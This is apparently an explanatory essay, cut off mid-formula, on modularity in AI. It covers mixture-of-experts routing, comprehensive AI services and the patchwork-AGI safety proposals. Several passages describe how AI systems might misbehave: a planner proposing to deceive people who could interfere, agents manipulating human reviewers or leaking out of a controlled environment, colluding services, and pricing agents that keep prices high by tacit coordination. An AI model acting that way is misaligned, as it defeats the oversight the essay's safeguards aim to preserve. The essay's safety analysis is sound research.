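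Researchers can also test whether a part can do its job alone. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) describes freezing the weights of a trained network and learning a mask that keeps or deletes each one. A penalty for every weight kept leaves only those needed for one task. Inverting the mask then deletes those weights and keeps the rest, which shows whether they were used only for that task. For example, if a network that adds and multiplies has weights used only for addition, it should still multiply without them but fail to add.

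Not every study finds parts that match human abilities. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) grouped the building blocks of three models from the Llama family by the skills associated with them. Each group had its own mixture of skills, but the skills didn't cluster into familiar categories such as memory or language. Retraining the blocks associated with a skill gave no clear advantage over retraining the same number of random blocks, and retraining every block worked best.

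Both results could be right. The MIT researchers found their specialised neurons side by side in the same layers, so each larger block could appear to do a little of everything. Whether a network looks modular depends on the size of the pieces that researchers examine.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Many of the largest language models have internal divisions by design. In an ordinary model, each layer contains a block of neurons that processes every token, which is a word or a piece of one. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this block with many separate blocks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, set out the calculation:

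1. The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x.
2. A small network called the router gives every expert a score for x.
3. The layer selects the experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into positive weights gᵢ. All other experts get a weight of zero and don't run.
4. Each selected expert calculates its own output, Eᵢ(x), and the layer adds these outputs together according to their weights:

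y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer runs the top two. A common weighting gives the first expert e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and the second 0.27, so y = 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x). The next mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and experts, so one token passes through many different combinations of experts before the output. An expert is only a fragment of a model and can't answer a question by itself, whereas a larger system might route whole tasks among separate agents that can.

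Developers adopted this design to save computing power. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025, has 128 experts in each layer and runs eight of them for each token, so it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Training usually includes a penalty for uneven use of the experts, because without it the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and the others learn little.

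### What the experts specialise in

Recent studies mostly find that the blocks called "experts" have narrower or stranger specialities than the subjects the name suggests, such as medicine or law. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by the experts that a standard model routed them to, and got clusters such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Herbst and colleagues labelled hundreds of experts automatically and concluded that the experts perform small tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX.

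Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that one expert covers many unrelated specialities. They used a sparse autoencoder to find, for each expert, the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. Random features would fall into about 16.6. The average was 11.3 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for a smaller open model, OLMoE. Expecting exactly one cluster is strict, since a broad subject like medicine could easily cover several, but the averages are still closer to a random mixture than to a single subject.

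They offer two explanations. Unrelated features seldom occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference, just as they can share a neuron. The penalty for uneven use may also contribute. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject across many experts to keep them all in use.

This conflicts less with Herbst and colleagues' finding than it seems to, because they labelled each expert by the text on which it had the most effect, and an expert can have one conspicuous job as well as many lesser ones. They also found that individual neurons inside experts match single concepts more closely than neurons in ordinary models do. Often a single neuron was enough to identify a concept almost perfectly. However, they tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

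The router does little processing of its own. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that it is a linear function of x, so tokens with similar internal representations must get similar scores. The earlier parts of the model, which produce x, therefore largely determine which experts run. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activates mostly the same experts in the first layer in both everyday text and computer code. The overlap shrinks in later layers, where x contains more information about the context. To explain what the experts do, researchers would have to understand these representations, which is an unsolved problem in ordinary models too.

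Some experts do general work. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared routing across nine subject areas in three models. In the layers the paper highlights, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30% and 70.5% of the total routing weight, whatever the subject. Words such as "the" and "suppose" consistently went to these experts, while technical terms were spread across the other experts. This looks like a shared core with specialised parts around it.

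How much the experts specialise also varies between models, so the basic design doesn't determine it. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared routing on Hebrew and English text and found that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model specialised in one language, against about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

### Removing an expert

An engineer can delete an expert by removing it from the router's list. The effect depends heavily on which expert is removed. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a few chosen experts from several models and compared the damage with that caused by random removals. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) removed half the experts in every layer of much larger models.

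| Model and test | Experts removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average of nine tests | Three "super experts" out of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same tests | Others chosen at random | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, writing code | Half, chosen for their small contribution | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, writing code | Half, chosen because the router used them least | 63.6 | 1.0 |

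The super experts produce extremely large signals in the early layers rather than holding a particular skill. Later layers rely on these signals to distribute attention among tokens, so the model can't work without the super experts, even though they are easy to delete. In DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, removing ten such experts out of more than 15,000 cut the average score on five hard tests from 75.6 to 1.8.

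Lasby and colleagues measured an expert's contribution by multiplying its weight gᵢ by the size of its output and averaging over the tokens for which it ran. This protects experts that run rarely but matter when they do, which explains the gap between the last two rows of the table. The result also depends on the sample text used to measure the contributions. The smaller models kept most of their coding ability when the sample was code, but it collapsed, in some cases to zero, when the sample was general web text. So coding seems to depend on particular groups of experts, even if no single expert is a coding expert. Coding ability also survived better than broad knowledge. The version of Qwen3-Coder that scored 61.9 on code fell from 75.0 to 69.2 on multiple-choice questions.

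### Training parts to be removable

If experts don't form clean groups naturally, designers can change the training. Wang, Bhagia and Min did this in EMO, a model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. They reasoned that the words in one document usually concern the same subject. During training, the router first selects a pool of experts for the whole document, then chooses each token's experts from that pool. The training uses no subject labels. They also had to balance the use of experts across many documents, because balancing it within a few would have spread each document over too many experts.

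The groups that emerged matched subjects such as health, elections, and film and music reviews. Keeping only the quarter of experts most relevant to a test subject lowered EMO's score by about one percentage point, compared with about ten for a standard model with the same structure. Keeping only an eighth lowered the scores by about 3 and 15 points, respectively. The complete EMO scored slightly higher than the standard model on one broad knowledge test (42.8 against 42.4) and slightly lower on the other four sets of tests, including school mathematics (12.0 against 13.9). Both models are weak by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the differences between the complete models would stay small at larger sizes.

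EMO also passed an early test of whether its parts can be replaced. The researchers took out 32 experts, trained them further and put them back. The complete model improved, but it didn't do as well as the 32 experts by themselves.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) went further and trained the parts separately, so that organisations could contribute private data to a shared model without handing the data over. The team first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters. Each data owner then takes a copy, adds one new expert beside the public one, and trains only that expert and its entry in the router. The new experts are never trained together, but the team can combine them afterwards because each was trained to work with the same frozen public expert.

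Adding seven experts, for data such as news, code and mathematics, raised the average score from 42.4 to 52.4. Training each expert with the frozen partner mattered. In a smaller version with three added experts, the average was 46.7 when the experts trained with the partner and 38.8 when they trained without it. Separately trained parts didn't fit together automatically, so the researchers had to train them for a common interface.

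The smaller version also provides one of the few direct measures of how much separation lowers performance. After some extra training of the router, it averaged 47.8. A single mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but used about twice as much computing power. With equal computing power, and so only half the data, the joint model scored 46.3. Separation therefore lowered the score by nearly four points when the two systems used the same data, but did not lower it when they used the same computing power.

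Removing the news expert worked as intended: the model became worse at writing news and barely changed on other tasks. This was an easy test because the public model already scored 76.0 on news writing and the complete model only 80.7. Removing the mathematics expert would be more revealing, since the complete model scored 48.5 on mathematics and the public model only 8.2. FlexOlmo does guarantee that deleting the news expert removes all influence of the news owner's files, because no other expert learned from them. But it can't remove what the public model learned about the same subject from other sources.

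### World model, planner and goals

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialize by kind of word, small task or source of data. A division by function matters more to people concerned about what an AI system might pursue. In the classical design for a planning system, a world model predicts the results of actions, a goal scores those results, and a planner searches for the actions with the best predicted score. An engineer can make a delivery robot save battery power instead of time by changing only the scoring.

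The alternative is a learned policy, a network that goes straight from a situation to an action. A policy trained for speed may be bad at saving power, and engineers can't fix it by editing the goal, because the goal has shaped weights throughout the network. They use policies anyway because planning can take a lot of computation. With ten possible actions at each step, a planner that looks six steps ahead may have to consider a million sequences. A policy needs only one pass through the network because training has, in effect, done much of the planning in advance.

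The world model can also become dependent on the system's goal. If a system is trained only for reward, nothing in the training makes it keep information that doesn't affect the reward. MuZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind introduced in 2019, had an internal model that learned to predict rewards, good moves and the value of positions, but was never required to reproduce the board. Such a system might not have learned the facts it would need for a new goal. Full separation would require it to store knowledge for goals it may never have. Separating the functions is therefore possible, but it takes more resources than training for one purpose, so designers will do it only when they need the flexibility.

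Some systems are only partly separable. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) combined a network that suggested moves and judged positions with a search through possible continuations. The network alone had a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale used for chess and Go, and with the search it reached 5,185. Engineers could switch off the search, and the world model was just the rules of Go. But the network had learned to judge positions by the chance of winning, so it would have needed retraining to aim for the largest possible margin of victory.

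The argument for fuller separation starts from how people already divide these functions. A company's board plans on behalf of shareholders. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies the knowledge and the action but tries to follow the patient's wishes. Someone with a coach supplies the goal and the effort, while the coach supplies the plan. AI could make such arrangements much more common, because software can provide planning or knowledge as a separate service and deliver the results in a standard form. Google Maps plans routes to destinations its users choose. An agent built on a language model often receives its goal as written text, so a user can change the goal without retraining the model.

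Language models also weaken the objection about cost. Their developers pay once for very broad knowledge, most of it irrelevant to any particular job, and spread the expense over many users with different goals, so knowledge that is useless for the current goal is not wasted.

But a written goal may not be the only one the system pursues. If an agent's planner, world model and goal-checker are three calls to the same language model, they share the same weights and any bias in them. The parts may then be separate only in the diagram, as with Parnas's modules. Supporters of separation accept that it might be hard to train a strong general planner without also giving it aims of its own, and that moving enough context between parts adds overhead. The two sides disagree more about how often separating the functions will be worth the overhead than about whether it can be done. Nobody has measured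 that overhead for a system with general abilities.

### Finding and controlling the interfaces

A single trained system can have separate internal parts, so the distinction between integrated and modular AI is less sharp than it sounds. Ordinary language models contain specialised parts, but as with the brain, this doesn't show that general intelligence needs them. Because of these parts, "a single model" is a poor description of what engineers can separate, which depends on whether people can identify the interfaces inside the system and control what passes through them.

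Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest several uses for such control. A developer could disable the experts associated with gambling in a product for children, or give only some users access to the experts that hold biomedical knowledge. A monitor could raise an alarm if a model used experts that normally handle creative writing to answer a mathematics question.

Their main experiment doesn't yet support the first two uses. It shows that a few experts are enough to handle a subject, but a developer who wants to withhold that subject needs to know that the remaining experts can't handle it. The inverted mask tests this. Until researchers run a similar test on EMO, there is better evidence that its subject groups can save memory than that they can be used to remove abilities.

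## General intelligence as a collection of bounded services

It is hard to find the boundaries inside a trained network, and harder to control what crosses them. Engineers could avoid this problem by building general intelligence from separate AI systems that each do one kind of job and exchange information through interfaces designed by people. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is the fullest account of this approach, which Drexler called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. "Comprehensive" means much the same here as "general" does in AGI, since the systems can together do any task, although no single system has to be able to do them all.

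Drexler argued against a picture of AI, then common in AI safety research, in which a single agent learns everything, rewrites itself to become more intelligent and pursues its own goals. Critics have objected to each step of his argument.

### What counts as a service

A service is a task done for a client, which may be a person or another program. It delivers a bounded result using bounded time and resources. Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, returns it in another language and is finished. It may translate better if it knows a lot of history, psychology and engineering, so the best translation service might have superhuman knowledge of the world, but it would apply that knowledge only to the text it was given.

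The bounds matter because, as Bostrom argues, agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Even a narrow goal can have this effect. Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that a machine meant to play the best possible chess could serve that goal by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies that such intermediate goals are worth pursuing only if the final goal has no limit in time or scope. A translation system that must return a page within seconds, and whose developers penalise it for using computing power, gains nothing by acquiring another data centre.

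Some services are agents. A self-driving car plans and acts, but each trip has a destination and an end. Drexler sees no need for an agent that has open-ended goals and also modifies itself.

A bounded task can still have unbounded effects. Rohin Shah, who summarised Drexler's report when it came out, suggested dividing a long task between a planner, which runs for an hour, and an executor, which carries out the next step. Both are bounded, but together they could do almost anything. Wei Dai, who also writes on AI alignment, objected that limiting the planner's time doesn't limit what it can propose. If asked for a cure for cancer, it might propose a plan that involves deceiving anyone who could interfere. Shah accepted this, but thought the problem was easier to deal with because the plan is a separate product that people can inspect before the executor carries it out.

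That helps only if somebody inspects and understands the plan, and a developer in a hurry could skip the check. Drexler himself gives an example of a badly chosen task. A system with internet access, trained to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts, might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. A service's safety therefore depends on what its task allows as well as on how much time and computing power it gets.

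### Learning a skill and using it

People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Drexler argues that discussions of superintelligence confuse learning with performance because the two go together in humans. But a brilliant engineer who could no longer form long-term memories would still seem intelligent. AI developers normally separate learning from performance by training a system, then stopping the training and releasing a fixed version. Rewards shape the system's behaviour during training, but it receives none when in use.

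This separation lets developers test a fixed system before they release it and pool what many copies experience. If 10,000 cars each drive 50 miles a day, a central training system receives half a million miles of experience a day, which one car would need 27 years to collect. Developers can also spread the cost of training over all 10,000 cars. An agent that learned only from its own experience and modified only itself would lose these advantages, so Drexler doesn't expect developers to improve AI that way.

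Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, objected that people learn new tasks quickly without retraining. A machine that could do the same would be more efficient than a set of fixed services, because developers wouldn't need to train a new service for each new task. It would also be the kind of AGI that safety researchers worry about. Shah added that a system can keep learning after its training ends, for instance by reading and keeping notes. It could study how to do something dangerous until it was confident of success, instead of having to learn from failed attempts.

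The weights of a released language model normally stay fixed while people use it, as Drexler expected. But the model can learn a new task from a few examples in its context, which is the quick learning Ngo described. Developers can test the fixed weights, but not everything the model might later learn from its context.

### Services that build other services

Any fixed list of services leaves out some tasks. Drexler deals with this by defining general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and treating that ability as a service too. When no existing service can do what a client wants, a group of development services interprets the request, asks for clarification and proposes a design. Other services build, test, monitor and upgrade the new system. Each job has an end, and none requires a system that is good at everything.

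Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a floor tile, and the gaps between tiles are tasks for which nobody has built a service yet. A service that develops other services covers a very large region, but it is slow to start because it needs more instructions and has to build a new service first.

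The same picture could be used to run the system. If a network represents each task t and each service s as a list of numbers, a program can send the task to the service that points most nearly in the same direction, which it measures by

cos θ = (t · s) / (|t| |s|).

The result is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. Suppose the first number stands for translation and the second for law, and translating a contract is represented as (0.8, 0.6). A general translation service at (1, 0) scores 0.8, a contract-drafting service at (0, 1) scores 0.6, and a legal translation service at (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.99. If no service scored high enough, the program could pass the request to the development services. Online shops were already using this kind of matching in 2019 to find products in catalogues with billions of entries.

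Matching finds the best service for a task, but it doesn't divide a task that needs several services. Ngo argued that many complex tasks don't divide easily. For example, to write about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of them from months of conversation and reading, and this impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another service to write the essay.

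Ngo objected to an AGI made of parts whose roles and interfaces people have to specify, or at least understand, not to the idea that an AGI could have parts. He expected a system that learned its own divisions to perform much better. Drexler can't avoid this objection by counting any useful computation as a service, because each lobe of the human brain would then be a service, and a collection of such services could be as dangerous as a single agent.

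Drexler replied, in correspondence with Shah, that most fields have few direct links to one another. Organic chemistry has little to do with ancient Greek, for example, and he attributed this to the subjects rather than to human brains. His 2019 report makes a similar point about companies. Running a chemical plant takes chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers, but whoever coordinates them needs only a little of what each of them knows. Shah suspected that the links seem sparse because people can't think about several fields at once. He pointed to academics who make large contributions by applying ideas from one field to another.

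Researchers could test this by training two networks on different tasks, allowing connections between them and measuring how strong the connections become. Large language models don't settle the question, because a network that can handle both Greek and chemistry may still have fairly separate skills inside, as the MIT experiment on specialised neurons suggested.

Services that are trained together can gain much of the performance of an integrated system, but they lose the transparency that made them attractive. Suppose that a keyboard's auto-correction and a translation service both rely on one language service, and that training sends their errors back to it. All three would improve, but the signals between them would come to suit the programs instead of human readers, and the interface would become as hard to inspect as one inside a trained network.

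### What a unified agent would add

Drexler rejects the claims that self-improving AI will produce AGI agents and that such agents will be too valuable to resist. He argues that AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training methods, making benchmarks and designing chips. Developers can automate these one at a time, and progress will speed up as they do, without any system having to rewrite itself. Customers want specific jobs done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single job requires every ability. A collection that can add any new service can do whatever an AGI agent could. One of its services would coordinate the rest behind a single interface, so a customer might not notice the difference.

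He adds that a unified agent would be harder to build. Like the collection, it would need machinery for every ability and a way to coordinate them. Putting all of this inside one system hides the complexity without reducing it. The designer would also have to fit everything into a single autonomous agent and find one goal that motivates all useful tasks and nothing else.

This shows that a unified agent can't be simpler than a collection if both need the same machinery. It doesn't show that joining the parts is difficult, or that the agent needs as much machinery as the collection. Ngo argued that people use mostly the same faculties for all their tasks, so it would be more efficient to combine services that need similar ones. Suppose training the shared faculties takes 90 units of effort and training each particular skill takes 10. A hundred services built separately would take 100 × (90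 + 10) = 10,000 units, while one system that built the shared part once would take 90 + 100 × 10 = 1,090. With the proportions reversed, the totals would be 10,000 and 9,010, so sharing would save only about 10%.

Drexler can accept that sharing knowledge between tasks is efficient without accepting that it requires a single agent, because many services could rely on one shared component. In his example, a driving system trained only on roads would rarely see a child chase a ball, though this is common in playgrounds. The system would drive more safely if it could consult a general model of human behaviour. But if most of the intelligence is in the shared component, the other services add little of their own.

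Shah based his objection on the success of end-to-end training. He expected structured systems, assembled from parts, to come first on any given task because they need less data and computing power. Single, integrated systems would overtake them as data and computing power became cheaper. By then people would be using structured systems for harder tasks, so at any given time structured systems would do the most complex work and integrated systems would do simpler work. He limited his claim to situations similar to those in training, and agreed that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar ones.

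Drexler doubted that anybody could train a general system end to end. He asked what inputs, outputs and measure of success would teach one system to hold a conversation, drive a car and do AI research. He also cited a 2017 translation system whose expert subnetworks had specialised without being assigned specialities, as a sign that even a single task leads to a division of labour. But most such specialities are too narrow or strange for a customer to recognise as services. Developers of language models also answered much of his question about training by teaching one network to predict text on every subject, then training it further on particular kinds of work.

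### The overseer and the heart of intelligence

An overseer has to combine the services when a new kind of task arrives. Ngo argued that it would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to keep running as long as the plans it supervised, possibly a very long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which would return them to their disagreement about whether a divided system can compete with an undivided one.

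Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process, because a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice only slows the company down. The system that takes over might receive an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats under discussion.

Drexler thought the pressure to remove humans from decisions would be weaker for strategy than for tactics. On a battlefield, waiting for a human decision can lead to defeat, whereas strategic decisions usually leave time for people to compare several proposals. This argument is convincing for rare, large decisions, such as whether to start a war, but less so for a company whose strategy is the sum of thousands of small choices, because no single choice seems important enough to need a person.

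The best-known objection to the whole approach is in Soares's 2022 essay *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, in which Soares responds to imaginary versions of other researchers and warns that the essay may misrepresent them. Soares expects either that the services will "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and so be too weak to matter, or that one of them will contain enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. Ngo had earlier described a similar dilemma as a matter of degree, in which more powerful services are harder to make safe but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

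Soares's version assumes that intelligence has a core, which restates the compact hypothesis, and the evidence for that is mixed. Ngo's version doesn't need this assumption, because a service with many skills would be harder to check than one with few, even if general intelligence were a collection of separate skills.

Drexler answers that he never required services to be weak. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (Drexler, 2026) describes an arrangement modelled on how human institutions handle large projects. Several AI systems propose competing plans, others look for faults in the plans, and people choose one. Specialised systems then carry out limited pieces of the chosen plan with fixed budgets, while others monitor the results. To do harm together, the systems would have to collude despite different training, different roles and few ways to communicate. Safety would come from this structure,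 so the designers wouldn't have to trust any one component.

This answers the claim that services must be either weak or fully aligned, but only if the components differ and aren't just separate calls to one model.

Soares also objects that there may not be enough time to build divided systems carefully, because other people will build undivided ones, which he expects to become catastrophic first. Drexler accepted part of this in 2019, writing that advanced services would make AGI agents easier to build and that people would probably build them unless somebody prevented it. He hoped that services would become powerful early enough to strengthen the world's defences beforehand. The report gives reasons why services should come first, but few reasons to expect a long gap before agents follow. Anyone with access to good planning services could try to connect them into an agent straight away.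 The economist Robin Hanson sided with Drexler against critics who expect one system to pull far ahead.

### What happened to the 2019 expectations

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI described GPT-2, and he reviewed the report section by section in 2023. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He conceded that language models significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument about complexity by showing how broad abilities could fit into a single system. He also thought that general agents were closer than he had expected and that developers would probably build them.

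He kept his main conclusion. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and written instructions, and he took this to show that general ability makes specialisation easier. He still knew of no good argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable group of agents with limited tasks.

| Expectation in 2019 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
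| Developers automate AI research piece by piece, without an agent that rewrites itself | Largely right. AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code, and the laboratories still train and release each new version |
| Learning stays separate from use | Right about the weights, but models also learn from their context |
| Different specialised systems provide different services | Mostly wrong for office work and programming, where a few general models do many jobs |
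| Broad tasks go to systems that coordinate many parts | Partly right, but the parts are often instances of the same model |
| A unified agent with general abilities offers little extra value | Doubtful. Developers sell general agents that work for long stretches, although users still set most of their tasks |

In *Import AI 441*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2026) credits Drexler with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services rather than as an independent agent. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* goes further and says that systems with many components have become dominant. It cites a 2024 article by Berkeley researchers, who wrote that such systems were producing more and more of the best results. But one large model with a search engine counts as a system with many components, so this doesn't show that the intelligence itself is divided.

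Drexler predicted how tasks would be divided among AI services more accurately than how the underlying models would be divided. A company today may use one service to write software, another to review it and a third to answer customers, each with its own instructions and permissions. All three may run on the same model weights. To the company, this looks like the world Drexler described, but an engineer who wanted to correct a bias in the reviewer might have to retrain the model behind all three.

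### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In Drexler's model, people develop services deliberately and decide how to combine them. General ability could also arise without planning, among agents that different companies built for their own purposes. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe this patchwork in *Distributional AGI Safety* and argue that safety research has neglected it by concentrating on single systems.

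The paper illustrates the idea with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. Together, the agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone.

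This is a weak example of general intelligence arising from a group, because the agents differ mainly in their tools. A single capable model could do every step if it had a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code. The example does show how quickly a group's abilities can change, since connecting an agent to a new tool or partner can give it an ability that no test of the agent alone would have revealed.

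Tomašev and colleagues expect many agents rather than one, mainly because of cost. The most advanced model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Suppose a company has 1,000 jobs. A large general model charges 20 cents per job, and a small specialised one charges 1 cent and can handle 900 of them. Sending every job to the large model costs $200. Sending 900 to the small model and the other 100 to the large one costs $9 + $20 = $29. Even if the small model fails at 100 of its jobs and the large one redoes them, the total is only $49, as long as the company notices the failures.

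The saving explains why specialists would survive alongside a general model. It doesn't show that general ability will appear in the group first, because the large model in this example can do all 1,000 jobs. The hypothesis that the group comes first holds only if single agents have serious gaps that others can fill.

Its evidence for such gaps is out of date. The paper says that most models can manage software tasks that take a person less than three hours. By late 2026, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The paper also notes that models can reason at the level of a doctoral student on hard problems and still make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. This unevenness gives agents a reason to rely on one another, but a group has less to add as single models improve. A patchwork may still exceed the best single system, even if that system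 is the first to count as an AGI.

How quickly a patchwork could form depends on how easily agents can work together. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents find tools and pass requests to one another. If connecting agents remains difficult, Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse. If it becomes nearly effortless, the network could grow faster than its safeguards. A better orchestrator could also cause a sudden jump in capability by assigning agents to tasks more skilfully, without any of them improving. People might be part of the system too, if agents set the objectives and hired humans for narrow or physical jobs.

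### Recognising a patchwork AGI

A company that trains a single AGI can test it before release, but a patchwork of agents may become general at no identifiable moment, and no one may be responsible for testing it. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of mental work to count as general. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate, since a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information might be acting as the network's core.

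Monitors can't test every possible group in advance, because thirty agents can form more than a billion groups of two or more, and each agent may have access to different tools. Monitors would instead have to watch the groups that actually form, and test the members separately to find out what the collaboration adds. If one member becomes able to do everything by itself, the network no longer meets the definition, even though the danger remains. Monitors therefore have to test both individual agents and groups, as the paper also recommends.

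### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, because they don't expect any one measure to be enough.

Market design, the most detailed layer, sets the rules under which agents trade. Agents would work in a controlled environment with monitored connections to the outside world. Each would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. Before accepting a high-risk job, an agent would have to deposit money, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Charges would discourage harm to others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for adding largely redundant material to a shared database, because such material makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast.

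The second layer sets minimum standards for individual agents, which should resist malicious instructions, keep records that people can audit, and stop when an authorised person tells them to. Stopping is harder in a network than in a single program, because switching off an agent that has passed parts of its job to five others leaves those five running. The system therefore has to keep track of all delegated work.

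The third layer is monitoring. Automated systems would watch for signs of risk and for emerging clusters, trained overseers would have the power to intervene, and testers would keep attacking the system to find weaknesses. The fourth layer is regulation from outside the market, including legal liability, insurance priced by risk, limits on how much computing power one group of agents can accumulate, and international standards.

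The layers protect well only if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four misses one dangerous event in ten and their failures are independent, all four will miss only one in 10,000. If they depend on the same AI model to judge what is dangerous, they may all miss the same one in ten. The paper states this condition, but it is hard to meet when a few companies supply most of the models.

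The controlled environment also has what the paper calls a leakage problem. Agents are economically useful because they affect the real world, and every channel they use to do so is a possible escape route. Human approval of important actions would help, but agents might produce more requests than people could review, or manipulate the reviewers. Safety checks take time and money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. The paper suggests safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but says the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

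### Aligning one system or governing many

Most safety methods are designed for a single system. Developers train it on human preferences, examine its reasoning and test it before release, and one organisation is responsible for the result. If general intelligence arrives as one integrated system, the central question is whether these methods work on something so capable and so hard to inspect.

Drexler's model gives developers more places to intervene. They can restrict what information a service receives, restore it from a saved copy so that it keeps no memory of earlier jobs, or have an independent service check its work. They can do all this without understanding its internal workings. Drexler acknowledged that the model wouldn't stop people from using safe services for harmful purposes, or prevent a group of services from starting to behave like an agent.

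In a patchwork, the group can cause harm even if every agent passes its own tests. Pricing programs, for instance, can learn to keep prices high by watching each other's prices, without exchanging messages. Blame is also hard to assign when a harmful result comes from many small decisions by agents with different owners. Preventing such harm is more like regulating an economy than training a mind. Tomašev and colleagues think this may be easier, because regulators can see and restrict messages and payments between agents more readily than they can interpret a neural network. That advantage shrinks as single agents become more capable, because more of the work happens inside them, where regulators can't see it.

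When many agents run on a few general models, a flaw in one model reaches every agent that uses it, and agents without serious flaws may still interact badly. *Distributional AGI Safety* points out that copies of one model are less likely to work against each other, which makes a group more coherent. The same tendency weakens oversight in Drexler's system, which needs its competing planners and critics to disagree. A designer could use copies of one model for the work and another company's model for the checks, but the two models may still share blind spots if their developers trained them on much of the same text.

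## When splitting a task among agents should help, in theory

Drexler and his critics disagreed about whether a divided system can compete with an undivided one, but neither side could calculate the answer. Several papers from 2026 try to, and they reach opposite conclusions. Part of the conflict comes from confusing how models are trained with how they are used. A developer can train one model on everything or a specialist for each kind of task. Someone using a trained model can give it a whole job or divide the job among several copies. A good argument for training specialists is not a reason to divide a job among copies, or vice versa.

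### The case for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious argument for many components in *Position*, where they call systems of cooperating agents necessary for mastering the full range of real-world tasks. Their mathematics compares how well two designs learn, so it bears more on whether such systems are competitive than on whether they are necessary.

They start with the cost of compromise. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, θ, and two equally common tasks. Its error is 4θ² on one task and (θ − 1)² on the other. Two specialists would choose θ = 0 and θ = 1 and make no errors. A single model that minimises its average error has to choose θ = 0.2, which gives errors of 0.16 and 0.64, or 0.4 on average. It ends up closer to the task whose error rises more steeply. For K tasks and many parameters, the penalty is roughly

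Σ (αₖ/2) (θ − θₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (θ − θₖ),

where αₖ is how common task k is, θₖ is the best setting for it, and Hₖ measures how steeply its error rises around that setting. Liao and colleagues call this the "Average Trap" and expect it to get worse as the tasks become more varied.

Their other argument is about data. Suppose each input is a list of D numbers. Ten evenly spaced examples cover a line, but covering a square at the same spacing takes 100, and covering a 50-dimensional space takes 10^50. Real inputs don't fill the space, however. The inputs for one task lie on a much thinner surface with d dimensions, as a sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. Liao and colleagues compare one learner that has to cover the whole space with K specialists that each cover one surface, while a router sends every input to the right specialist. With N training examples, the errors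 shrink as

- one learner: N^(−1/D)
- routed specialists: K · N^(−1/d)

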